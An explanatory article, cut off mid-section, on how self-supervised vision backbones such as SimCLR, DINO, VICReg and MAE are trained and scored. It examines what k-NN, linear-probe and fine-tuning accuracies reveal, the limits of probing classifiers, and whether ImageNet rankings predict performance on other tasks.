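# What downstream accuracy and its alternatives reveal about self-supervised vision models

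## Self-supervised vision models and how they are scored

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on a task made from unlabelled data. In computer vision the data are photographs, and the task might be to match two altered views of one photograph or to fill in its missing parts. The task is only a means of producing a network that turns any image into a list of numbers, called features, which a later program can use to recognise objects, outline them or estimate how far away they are. The main appeal of this approach is that collecting photographs costs much less than labelling them.

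The backbone is the part of the network that researchers keep after this pretraining. Two common designs are ResNet-50 and the vision transformer (ViT). ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch with a vector. It adds another vector, the class token, to gather information from the whole image. Most of the models below were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the class labels until testing.

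### One image through backbone and projector

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two views of each photograph, each with its own random crop, colour distortion and blur. A ResNet-50 backbone turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers, called the representation. A much smaller network, the projector, then turns the representation into a vector of 128 numbers, called the embedding. The training loss depends only on the embeddings. After pretraining, researchers discard the projector and use the representation for everything else.

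The embedding is discarded after training, even though the loss is computed on it, because linear classifiers trained on the representation beat those trained on the embedding by more than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues suspected that the projector removes information about the alterations, since the loss favors embeddings that stay the same when an image is altered. To check, they added rotation to the alterations and trained small networks to predict from each vector which of four rotations had been applied to an image. The networks were right 67.6% of the time using the representation and 25.6% using the embedding, where guessing gives 25%. A measurement made on embeddings therefore may not hold for representations of the same images.

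### The training families

SimCLR belongs to the contrastive family. In a batch of N images there are 2N views, and each view has one partner and 2(N − 1) wrong candidates. For a view i with partner j the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where z is an embedding, sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over every view except i, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when partners lie close together and other images lie far away. It works better with many wrong candidates, and a batch of 8,192 images supplies 16,382 of them for each view. MoCo, another contrastive method, can do with smaller batches because it draws the wrong candidates from a memory bank.

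Clustering methods compare groups of images instead of single ones. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) describes the two best known. DeepCluster sorts the representations into clusters with the k-means algorithm, trains on the cluster numbers as labels, and repeats. SwAV forms its clusters during training and balances the assignments so that the images don't all end up in one cluster.

Self-distillation uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) built DINO this way in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student receives both large and small ones. Each outputs a probability distribution, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher, so the student learns to produce the same output from a small crop of a dog's ear as the teacher does from a crop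 showing most of the dog. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's and receive no gradient updates.

VICReg, the method of Bardes and colleagues, has neither wrong candidates nor a teacher. It is the usual example of a covariance-regularised method, and its loss adds up three quantities over a batch of embeddings:

- invariance, the mean squared distance between the two embeddings of each image;
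- variance, a penalty on every coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch drops below 1;
- covariance, the sum of the squared covariances between different coordinates, divided by the number of coordinates.

The first two have a weight of 25 and the last has a weight of 1. The projector here widens the vector from 2,048 numbers to 8,192.

Masked prediction, by contrast, needs no pair of views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut an image into patches and remove 75% of them at random. For a standard image of 196 patches, the backbone of their masked autoencoder (MAE) receives 49. A small second network, the decoder, takes the backbone's output together with placeholders for the gaps and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches. MAE has no projector in the sense above, but researchers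 likewise discard its decoder after pretraining. I-JEPA also predicts hidden content, but it predicts features instead of pixels, a distinction that Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw in *CODI*.

These families overlap. Dai and colleagues list DINO among the clustering methods, whereas the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) classifies it as self-distillation rather than clustering. DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, match views but also use a masked-patch task.

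### Collapse, and why the loss says little

Every method that matches views has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the network outputs the same vector for every image. All pairs then match perfectly, but the features are worthless. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, features differ from image to image but vary along only a few of the available directions. VICReg's loss has a separate term to prevent each form. The variance term keeps the embeddings from shrinking to a point, and the covariance term keeps the coordinates from all carrying the same information. Contrastive methods rely on pushing the embeddings of different images apart to prevent collapse.

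DINO relies on two operations on the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average so that no single coordinate dominates, and sharpening keeps the distribution from going flat. When Caron and colleagues removed either one, the student and teacher agreed completely because their outputs no longer depended on the image. Without centring, the entropy of the teacher's output also fell to zero. DINO's loss is the sum of that entropy and the disagreement between student and teacher, so it reached its lowest possible value even though the run had failed. In another test, they removed the moving-average teacher, and classification accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

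A low loss can be misleading even when the representations haven't collapsed. Chen and colleagues varied SimCLR's temperature and whether embeddings were scaled to equal length. They then measured how often the network picked the right partner among 4,096 examples and how accurate a linear classifier was afterwards. In one setting, the network found the partner 92.1% of the time and the classifier reached 57.0%. In the setting with the best classifier accuracy, 64.4%, the network found the partner less often, 87.8% of the time. Making the training task harder doesn't always help either. At a higher temperature, the network found the partner only 59.1% of the time and the classifier reached 58.0%. Part of the reason a low loss can mislead is that two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so a network can match them by colour histogram without any information about objects. SimCLR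 distorts colour heavily to prevent this.

The loss is even less useful for comparing models from different families, because a squared error in pixels and a cross-entropy between two distributions have no common scale. Developers instead choose settings by checking accuracy on labelled images, as Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) point out in *RankMe*. The labels therefore determine which model is kept, even though they are never used to update the weights. *RankMe* proposes a score that needs no labels and is based on how many directions the embeddings occupy.

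### The standard scores

A downstream task is a labelled task, usually ImageNet classification, on which researchers test pretrained features. The common scores differ mainly in how much of the network may change.

| Score | Backbone | Part that learns from labels |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) | frozen | none; the most similar labelled images vote on the class |
| Linear probe | frozen | one linear classifier on top of the features |
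| Full fine-tuning | trainable | the backbone and a new linear classifier |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | trainable | the same, with typically 1% or 10% of the labels |

Most papers lead with the linear probe's accuracy on test images, which is high when a flat boundary can separate the classes in feature space. Caron and colleagues added k-NN because they found the linear probe and fine-tuning sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. For MoCo v2 with a ResNet-50 backbone, they list a k-NN accuracy of 61.9% and a linear-probe accuracy of 71.1%. Dai and colleagues report 61.8% and 43.1% for the same method and backbone. The near-identical k-NN figures suggest that the features were the same and that the 28-point difference came from how the probe was trained.

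Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) give a full picture of current practice in *Growing to See*. They compared MAE and DINOv3 models that start shallow and gain layers during pretraining with models of fixed depth. For k-NN, they froze the backbone, stored the class token of every ImageNet training image, and classified each image by a vote among the 10, 20, 100 or 200 most similar stored images, reporting whichever number worked best. For the linear probe, they joined the class token to the average of the patch vectors and trained a single layer for 25,000 steps at seven learning rates, again reporting the best result. They also scored the models on labelling the regions of a scene and estimating depth, which are called dense tasks because they need an answer for every pixel or patch. For these tasks, they again froze the backbone and applied a linear layer at each patch. They fine-tuned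 the whole backbone only in a separate experiment on MAE models.

In this protocol, the team picked the number of neighbours and the learning rate on the same images that supplied the final score, which can slightly inflate the result. The term "linear probe" can also refer to several procedures. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses one probe for the average patch vector, another for the class token, and two that first learn which patches to weigh most, each at the best of 25 settings.

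The choice of score matters most for masked prediction. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues briefly pretrained a fixed-depth MAE, which scored 31.4% with k-NN, 60.3% with a linear probe and 82.2% after fine-tuning. In earlier work, He and colleagues deepened MAE's decoder from one block to eight, which raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Their explanation is that with a shallow decoder, the last layers of the backbone specialise in reconstructing pixels. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task, whereas a linear probe uses the frozen layers unchanged.

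### Comparing two rankings

Because the scores have different scales, researchers often check only whether two of them rank models in the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Four large MAE models from *Growing to See* provide an example. One has a fixed depth, and the others use Stacking, MIDAS and LIDAS, three ways of choosing which layers to copy as the network grows. The ranks are in brackets.

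| Model | k-NN (%) | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | 31.06 (4) | 75.12 (3) | 86.79 (4) |
| Stacking | 31.90 (3) | 72.40 (4) | 86.81 (2) |
| MIDAS | 40.28 (2) | 76.53 (2) | 86.80 (3) |
| LIDAS | 44.59 (1) | 78.03 (1) | 86.84 (1) |

Without ties, Spearman's rho equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Between the linear probe and fine-tuning, the differences are 1, 2, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and rho is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Kendall's tau is based on pairs of models instead. Four of the six pairs are in the same order under both scores and two are in the opposite order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Between k-NN and the linear probe, only one pair changes order, which gives a rho of 0.8 and a tau of about 0.67.

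Both statistics ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The fine-tuned accuracies above span 0.05 points and come from a single run each, so their order may well be noise. Both statistics still give that order as much weight as the order of the linear probe accuracies, which span more than five points. They are also unreliable for small samples. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those would give a rho of 0.8 or more against any fixed ranking, so a value that high would occur by chance one time in six.

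Larger comparisons are more trustworthy. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 models by five ImageNet scores. The k-NN and linear-probe rankings were almost the same when the features were normalised (rho = 0.99). The full fine-tuning ranking agreed least with the others, with an average rho of 0.79.

### Three questions about one set of features

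All of these scores measure how useful the features are, that is, how well a later program can do a given task with them. This may be all that someone choosing a backbone needs to know.

Apart from accuracy, a model can be described by how its features are arranged. They may vary along many directions or only a few, and images may form tight groups or spread out evenly. Measuring these properties requires no labels. Experiments are needed to find out whether they predict accuracy, and the results are usually reported as a rank correlation.

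Another question is which properties of images the features represent, such as shape, colour, texture or position. The rotation test on SimCLR examined one such property, and showed that the representation contains the image's orientation even though the training loss rewarded embeddings that did not depend on it. ImageNet accuracy would probably not have revealed this, because rotating a picture of a dog does not change its label.

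## What a linear probe's accuracy does and does not show

Suppose that a linear probe on frozen features tells cows from camels in 97% of new photographs. A common conclusion is that the features represent the animal. Most of the debate about such conclusions comes from research on language models. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of that research, notes that authors take a good score to show the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these words. At least three different claims could be meant:

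- The information is present, so that someone with unlimited computing power could work out the label from the features.
- The information is extractable, so that a simple reader such as a linear probe can get at it.
- The network uses the information, so that its own output would change if the information did.

### Information that is present

Mutual information measures what is present. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about a label Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the image X. The mutual information is then

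I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

With equally many cows and camels, H(Y) is 1 bit, and photographs that always settle which animal they show supply the whole bit. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, sets a limit for any function f of the image:

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

A frozen backbone is a fixed function of the image, so its features cannot contain more information about the image's label than the image itself does, however many photographs were used in pretraining. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) point out in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* that no representation beats the raw image when measured by how much information it contains about the label.

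*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the same theorem to BERT, a language model. Two different sentences almost never produce the same outputs, so a powerful enough program could recover a sentence from BERT's outputs. The outputs therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to a vision network with random weights if it never maps two different images to the same vector.

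What features "represent" depends mostly on how the probe is limited. Laina and colleagues call the probe's simplicity a necessary bottleneck, because without it the best probe would take the raw image as its input. A linear probe can only add up weighted features, so a property counts as extractable if such sums separate the images that have it from those that don't.

### Information that the network uses

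A property can be easy to extract from a network and still have no effect on its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a vision transformer they had fine-tuned with labels to count black shapes. They ran the network on two images, one with an extra shape, and copied the vector of one patch from one run into the other. If this changes the answer, the network uses something in that vector.

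In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from patches containing a shape more than 90% of the time, but copying those vectors had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the vector of a shape that appeared in both images could switch the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the class token collects the count from the patches in the middle layers and no longer uses them at the end.

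Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports that researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Belinkov describes a related experiment on language models. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from the features by deleting every direction that linear probes could use to predict it, and found that properties that had been easy to predict did not always matter much to the model's performance.

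A self-supervised backbone doesn't output labels, so it "uses" information only if that information affects the pretraining loss or some later program. In the rotation test on SimCLR, for example, an image's orientation could be extracted from the representation but hardly at all from the embedding, which the loss depends on. Pretraining therefore made little or no use of orientation.

### The argument from a good score

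Even if "represent" means no more than "make extractable", the argument from a good score needs several premises:

1. The probe predicts the label on new images.
2. The probe is too weak to work the label out alone.
3. Nothing else in the data goes with the label.
4. Therefore the features represent the label.

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy on new images directly, but the number means little without a comparison. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, and lists the usual baselines: always guessing the most common label, the same probe on a network with random weights, and a separate model trained for the task and not limited to frozen features. The score also depends on how the probe is trained, as the two very different scores for MoCo v2 suggest.

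It is harder to establish that the probe is weak. On ResNet-50 features, a linear probe for ImageNet has 2,048 weights for each of 1,000 classes, or about two million in total, which is more than the number of training photographs. A linear probe can also do well on features from an untrained network. Each unit in a network with random weights computes some non-linear function of the image, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed this in a simulation with two hidden coordinates, where a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the untrained network was about 100 units wide.

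Their test on DINOv3 gave a less extreme result. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two drawing styles, with four people and two animals in varying positions, and trained linear probes to predict the twelve position coordinates from the class token. They scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in a coordinate that the probe explains. The average was 0.88 for pretrained DINOv3 and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. However, the probes used a fixed penalty on large weights, which put the random features at a disadvantage. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty, the random network reached 0.66. Pretraining still made a clear difference, especially for the small animals, but the random network achieved much of the pretrained model's original score without it.

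### Cues that go with the label

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. Suppose 90% of each animal's photographs follow this pattern and the other 10% show the opposite background. If a backbone's only feature is high for grass and low for sand, a probe that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is 90% accurate, although the feature contains nothing about either animal's body.

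A probe that identifies cows by the grass behind them will score 90% again on new images that follow the same pattern, so testing on those images doesn't expose the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues blame the practice of shuffling all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that grass is not part of being a cow, but shuffling hides that difference. Testing only on cows on sand would reveal the probe's reliance on the background, because it would get every image wrong.

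The background alone allows at most 90% accuracy, so the probe with 97% accuracy must also use other information. That could be the animal's shape, but it could also be the colour of its coat or anything else that differs between the two sets of photographs.

A probe can also rely on the background when the features do contain information about the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the thought experiment into a simulated dataset in which the animal features determine the label, but the background features have values a hundred times larger. A probe then needs very large weights to use the animal features, and most ways of training a probe favour small weights.

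In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that linear classifiers could often predict invisible properties of an image from frozen features, such as how it had been compressed or which make of camera took it. In ImageNet, compression and class are weakly linked, with an association of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test stronger links, the team assigned each class one of 22 compression settings, applied it to a chosen share of the class's images, and trained ResNet-50 networks on the results. As the link grew stronger, k-NN accuracy rose on test images with the same link, but strong links lowered accuracy on the original test images.

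Those networks learned from labels, so the result does not directly apply to self-supervised ones. Stojnić and colleagues also found that training with colour distortion, blur and conversion to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to such traces. DINOv2 uses all three, and earlier work found it among the least sensitive models. Backgrounds are probably a more serious problem for methods that match views, because two crops of one photograph often share a background and the loss does not penalise the network for using it.

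The remedy is to test the probe on images in which the suspected cue has changed. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. With DINOv3's averaged patch vectors, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, so the probes relied partly on the style and partly on something that both styles share. This test works only for cues that someone has thought of.

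### How much of the representation a probe reads

Even when a probe succeeds for the right reason, saying that a model "represents" a property can overstate how much of the model's output that property explains. Kutluozen and colleagues also reversed the regression to measure how much of the variation in DINOv3's class token the twelve positions account for. They accounted for 18%, compared with 2% with random weights. No twelve numbers could account for all the variation by a linear rule, so these figures need to be compared with the maximum possible. In one drawing style, the maximum was 61% and the positions reached 21%, about a third of it.

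A probe's accuracy can rise while the property it predicts accounts for less of the variation in the features. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model in the test, the probes' R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variation that the positions account for fell from about 26% to 17%. So a probe can be very accurate even when the features mostly vary with something else. But a low share doesn't prove that a property is unimportant, since the share is also low for properties that lie along a curve or along directions with little variation.

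### A property that a linear probe misses

A low score is not good evidence that a property is absent. Laina and colleagues show why with red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, each of which forms its own tight cluster in a space of two features. Suppose the clusters are equally large and lie at the corners of a square:

| Cluster | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 × feature 2 |
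|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circles | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red circles | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Feature 2 alone gives the shape, so a linear probe for shape scores 100%. For colour, the average red image and the average blue image both lie at the exact centre of the square. Any weight that helps the probe with squares hurts it equally with circles. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss therefore ends with every weight at zero and a probability of 50% for each colour, which is chance. (A line that cuts off one corner would get three of the four clusters right, but it has a higher loss, so training doesn't settle on it.)

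Yet the features determine the colour completely. Every cluster has a single colour, so k-NN makes no mistakes, and the product in the last column is −1 for every red image and 1 for every blue one. Reverse probing, which predicts the cluster from the labels, also detects the pattern.

MAE's k-NN accuracy was even lower than its modest linear-probe accuracy. Pure clusters would have made its k-NN accuracy high, so they do not explain the linear-probe result. Another possible cause of a low score is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than its feature space has dimensions. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a linear probe can then fail even when each property has its own direction.

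A probe with a hidden layer could compute the product and find the colour. But it could also do more of the computation itself, which undermines the premise that the probe is weak. Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this trade-off, and they tried nearly all of them first on language models.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorisation. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using features from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy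 on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the small gain on the real task may come from memorization. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, can also change how two sets of features compare. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe relies on this.

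Pimentel and colleagues object that memory is a real part of knowing a language, so a probe shouldn't count as bad because it memorises well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, but disputes that success on such labels is due to the probe alone. The features may have helped by making each word easy to identify.

Control tasks are also hard to apply to photographs, which don't recur the way words do. If each photograph had its own random label, a probe would have no way to predict the labels of new ones. Assigning random labels to whole ImageNet classes would make the labels of new photographs predictable, but mainly because good features separate the classes, so a high control score would no longer indicate memorising.

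### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard the probe has to work as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagined that Alice has the features and labels of a dataset, Bob has only the features, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, called the online code, the two agree in advance on a type of probe and a way to train it. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to predict the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, so the total is

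L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | its features),

where pᵢ is the probe after its i-th round of training. If the probe needs many examples to learn the task, its early predictions are poor and the code is long, however accurate it is at the end. A second version, the variational code, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights. The two gave similar results.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on random labels. The online code length was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on this layer, eight had higher accuracy on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real labels. Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly. In a similar test, accuracy was 97.8% on a trained first layer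 and only slightly lower, 95.7%, on an untrained one, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

A short code shows that some rule connecting features and labels is easy to learn, but that rule may be wrong. For example, a probe needs very few examples to learn to predict "cow" from grass. If it then gives the likelier of two animals a probability of 0.9, each label takes −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits on average, instead of 1. The code is about half as long even though the probe has used no information about the animals themselves. Control tasks don't reveal this problem either, because a background cue raises the score on real labels without helping on random ones.

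### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text has, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore began by fixing a family V of predictors that the reader may use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p(label) that any predictor in V can reach from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest value without X. The usable information is

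I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. A backbone seems to do this when it turns pixels that a linear probe can barely use into features that it can use easily. Xu and colleagues also proved that usable information can be estimated reliably from a limited sample when V is not too complex, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors.

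In the four-cluster example, the features hold 1 bit of usable information about shape and none about colour if V contains only linear predictors, but 1 bit about each if the predictors may also multiply the two features. The features are the same in both cases, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either family. Linear predictors are a good choice for someone who plans to put a linear layer on a frozen backbone, and the linear probe is close to the right measurement for that purpose. The choice is much harder to justify when the aim is to describe what the features contain. Usable information also does not show why a prediction works. For example, the background feature alone supplies about 0.53 bits about whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel.

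## Whether testing on many tasks solves the problem

Someone who only has to choose a backbone could reasonably be unmoved by these objections. If a model does well at everything people want from it, it may not matter whether it recognises cows by their shape or by the grass. On this view, ImageNet accuracy is inadequate only because ImageNet is one task. Other tasks would expose what it misses. For example, a backbone that relies on grass would do badly on cows in barns, and one that has lost colour would do badly at telling ripe fruit from unripe. With enough tasks, every flaw that matters would lower at least one score, and any flaw that lowered none could arguably be ignored.

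Testing on more tasks is useful to the extent that the tasks rank models differently. If ImageNet accuracy predicted all the other scores, there would be little point in measuring them.

### Thirteen models with one architecture

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, compared 13 self-supervised models on 40 tasks. Every model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the differences came mostly from the training method. Some tasks were many-shot classification, with plenty of labels, and others were few-shot classification, with 20 labelled images for each of five classes. The rest were object detection, segmentation and estimating which way each visible surface faces.

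ImageNet accuracy went closely with many-shot accuracy and less closely with the others. The published scores give these rank correlations for the 13 models:

| Task | Spearman's rho with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Many-shot classification, linear classifier, average of 11 datasets | 0.89 |
| Surface direction, mean error | 0.46 |
| Object detection, frozen backbone | 0.19 |
| Segmentation | 0.19 |
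| Skin lesions, few-shot | −0.16 |

With 13 models, two unrelated rankings would give a rho above 0.56 or below -0.56 about one time in twenty, so only the first row is clearly different from zero. Small changes in score could also reorder much of the segmentation ranking, because eight of the 13 scores lie between 0.294 and 0.298. The skin lesion result is less likely to be noise. MoCo-v1 had the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy but the highest accuracy on skin lesions, 53.8%. SwAV was first on ImageNet and scored 47.1% on lesions, with a margin of error of only about half a point.

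Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, also used only ResNet-50 backbones but varied the pretraining images. They trained 30 backbones with four methods on photographs of objects, places, human actions and indoor scenes, then froze the backbones and tested them on 20 tasks. They sorted the tasks by whether the answer concerns the whole image or each pixel, and by whether it is semantic (what something is) or structural (how many things there are, how far away they are, how the camera moved).

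ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance on other semantic tasks on whole images. For other kinds of tasks, the correlation was weaker and sometimes negative. It was most negative for structural tasks on whole images, such as counting objects. Those tasks use nearly the same kind of classifier and loss as ImageNet classification, so the form of the answer can't explain the negative correlation. Among the methods, MoCo v2 tended to do better on tasks with an answer for each pixel, and SwAV on classification.

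The varied pretraining images make these correlations harder to interpret. Kotar and colleagues found that, in each of the four cases they checked, the best backbone was one pretrained on images similar to those in the task. A backbone trained on indoor scenes may do badly on ImageNet and well on indoor depth simply because of its pretraining images, which would weaken the correlation even if the training methods ranked the same on both tasks.

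### A benchmark in which the tasks agree

Goldblum, Souri and colleagues present the main evidence on the other side in *Battle of the Backbones*. In more than 1,500 training runs, they compared publicly available backbones on classification, detection, segmentation, image retrieval and tests with unfamiliar kinds of images. They converted each score into a number of standard deviations above or below the average backbone. For most pairs of tasks, the Spearman correlation between the backbones' scores was above 0.8, and they concluded that good backbones tend to be good at everything.

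Retrieval was an exception, with a rho of 0.49 against classification. The low correlation was mostly due to MAE and MiDaS (a network trained with labels to estimate depth). Without these two models, it rose to 0.8.

The studies probably disagree because they compared different sets of models. Goldblum and colleagues included supervised networks, networks trained on captioned images, several architectures, and pretraining sets that ranged from ImageNet-1k to about two billion images. More data and a better architecture can help with every task, so mixing weak and strong models makes performance on all the tasks look correlated. Ericsson and colleagues held the architecture and the data fixed, so their models differed only in training method. Even in *Battle of the Backbones*, the better training method depended on the task when the pretraining sets were of similar size. Backbones trained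 without class labels did better at classification and retrieval, while supervised ones kept a clear lead in detection and segmentation.

ImageNet accuracy is a decent guide for choosing among all the models available for download, but a much worse one for comparing two ways of training the same network, which is what most papers on self-supervised learning do.

### Which ImageNet score predicts other classification tasks

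The choice of ImageNet score matters even when the later task is classification. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested their 26 models on eleven other classification datasets with k-NN, a linear probe and full fine-tuning. On average, the ImageNet linear probe best predicted how the models ranked on these datasets, with a rho of 0.85, followed closely by k-NN at 0.84.

The exception was fine-tuning on a new dataset. The best predictor of those results was ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of the labels, rather than all of them. Marks and colleagues suggest this is partly because the new datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so training on them takes closer to the number of steps used with 10% of the labels. Models with almost the same accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet had very different accuracies after fine-tuning on some of the new datasets.

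The accuracy of the predictions also depended on how the new dataset differed from ImageNet. When it had different classes, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet predicted k-NN accuracy there with a rho of 0.96, while the rho for full fine-tuning on ImageNet was 0.62. All the predictions were worse when the classes stayed the same and the style of the pictures changed. The predictions are also only about how the models rank, so accuracy on a dataset of bird species can be far below ImageNet accuracy even if the models keep their order.

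Marks and colleagues left out segmentation, detection and depth because testing them would have taken too many resources. Their high correlations are therefore consistent with the many-shot row of the table above but provide no evidence about the other rows.

### Tasks that need geometry

Chen, Marks and Cheng (2024), in *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*, filled much of this gap. They tested 22 models, all pretrained on ImageNet-1k, on eight tasks that don't require knowing what an object is called. For most tasks, they froze the backbone and trained a decoder, a small network that turns patch features into a prediction for each pixel. For correspondence, which means finding the same physical point in two photographs, they compared features directly.

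They then fitted a straight line to predict each task's scores from ImageNet linear-probe accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in a task's scores between models that the line accounts for.

| Task | R² |
|---|---|
| Choosing the more similar of two images | 0.78 |
| Separating objects from background | 0.70 |
| Correspondence, single objects | 0.36 |
| Depth, single objects | 0.34 |
| Surface direction, single objects | 0.27 |
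| Depth, indoor scenes | 0.23 |
| Surface direction, indoor scenes | 0.08 |
| Correspondence, indoor scenes | 0.03 |

All eight trends were positive, but ImageNet accuracy was close to useless for predicting how well models estimated the geometry of indoor scenes. Chen, Marks and Cheng also report that among seven contrastive methods, higher ImageNet accuracy went with worse depth and surface estimates. With only seven models and R² values of 0.13 and 0.31, that trend could easily be due to chance.

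The comparison of MAE with MaskFeat is more informative. The two models had the same architecture and pretraining images, but MAE predicts missing pixels, while MaskFeat predicts a summary of the edge directions in each missing patch. For indoor scenes, estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth for 66% of pixels with MAE and 80% with MaskFeat. For correspondence in scenes, MAE scored 6.6% and MaskFeat 27.9%. Chen, Marks and Cheng attribute MaskFeat's better results to the edge directions. This is plausible, but one pair of models can't rule out other differences in training as the cause.

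The decoder is not linear and may be too strong a probe. In a check described in the supplement to the published version (2025), replacing the decoder with a linear probe lowered the R² for separating objects from background from 0.70 to 0.57 but left the ranking of the models much the same. The check covers only that task, not depth or surface direction, where the correlations are weak. The weak correlations for correspondence don't have this problem because they were measured without a decoder.

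### Classification improves while patch features get worse

All these studies compare different models, so something other than the training method could explain part of the disagreement. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) observed the disagreement within a single training run. They trained a vision transformer with seven billion parameters for a million steps and tested it during training with two linear probes. One classified ImageNet images from the class token. The other labelled each patch of the images in Pascal VOC, a segmentation dataset, and was scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

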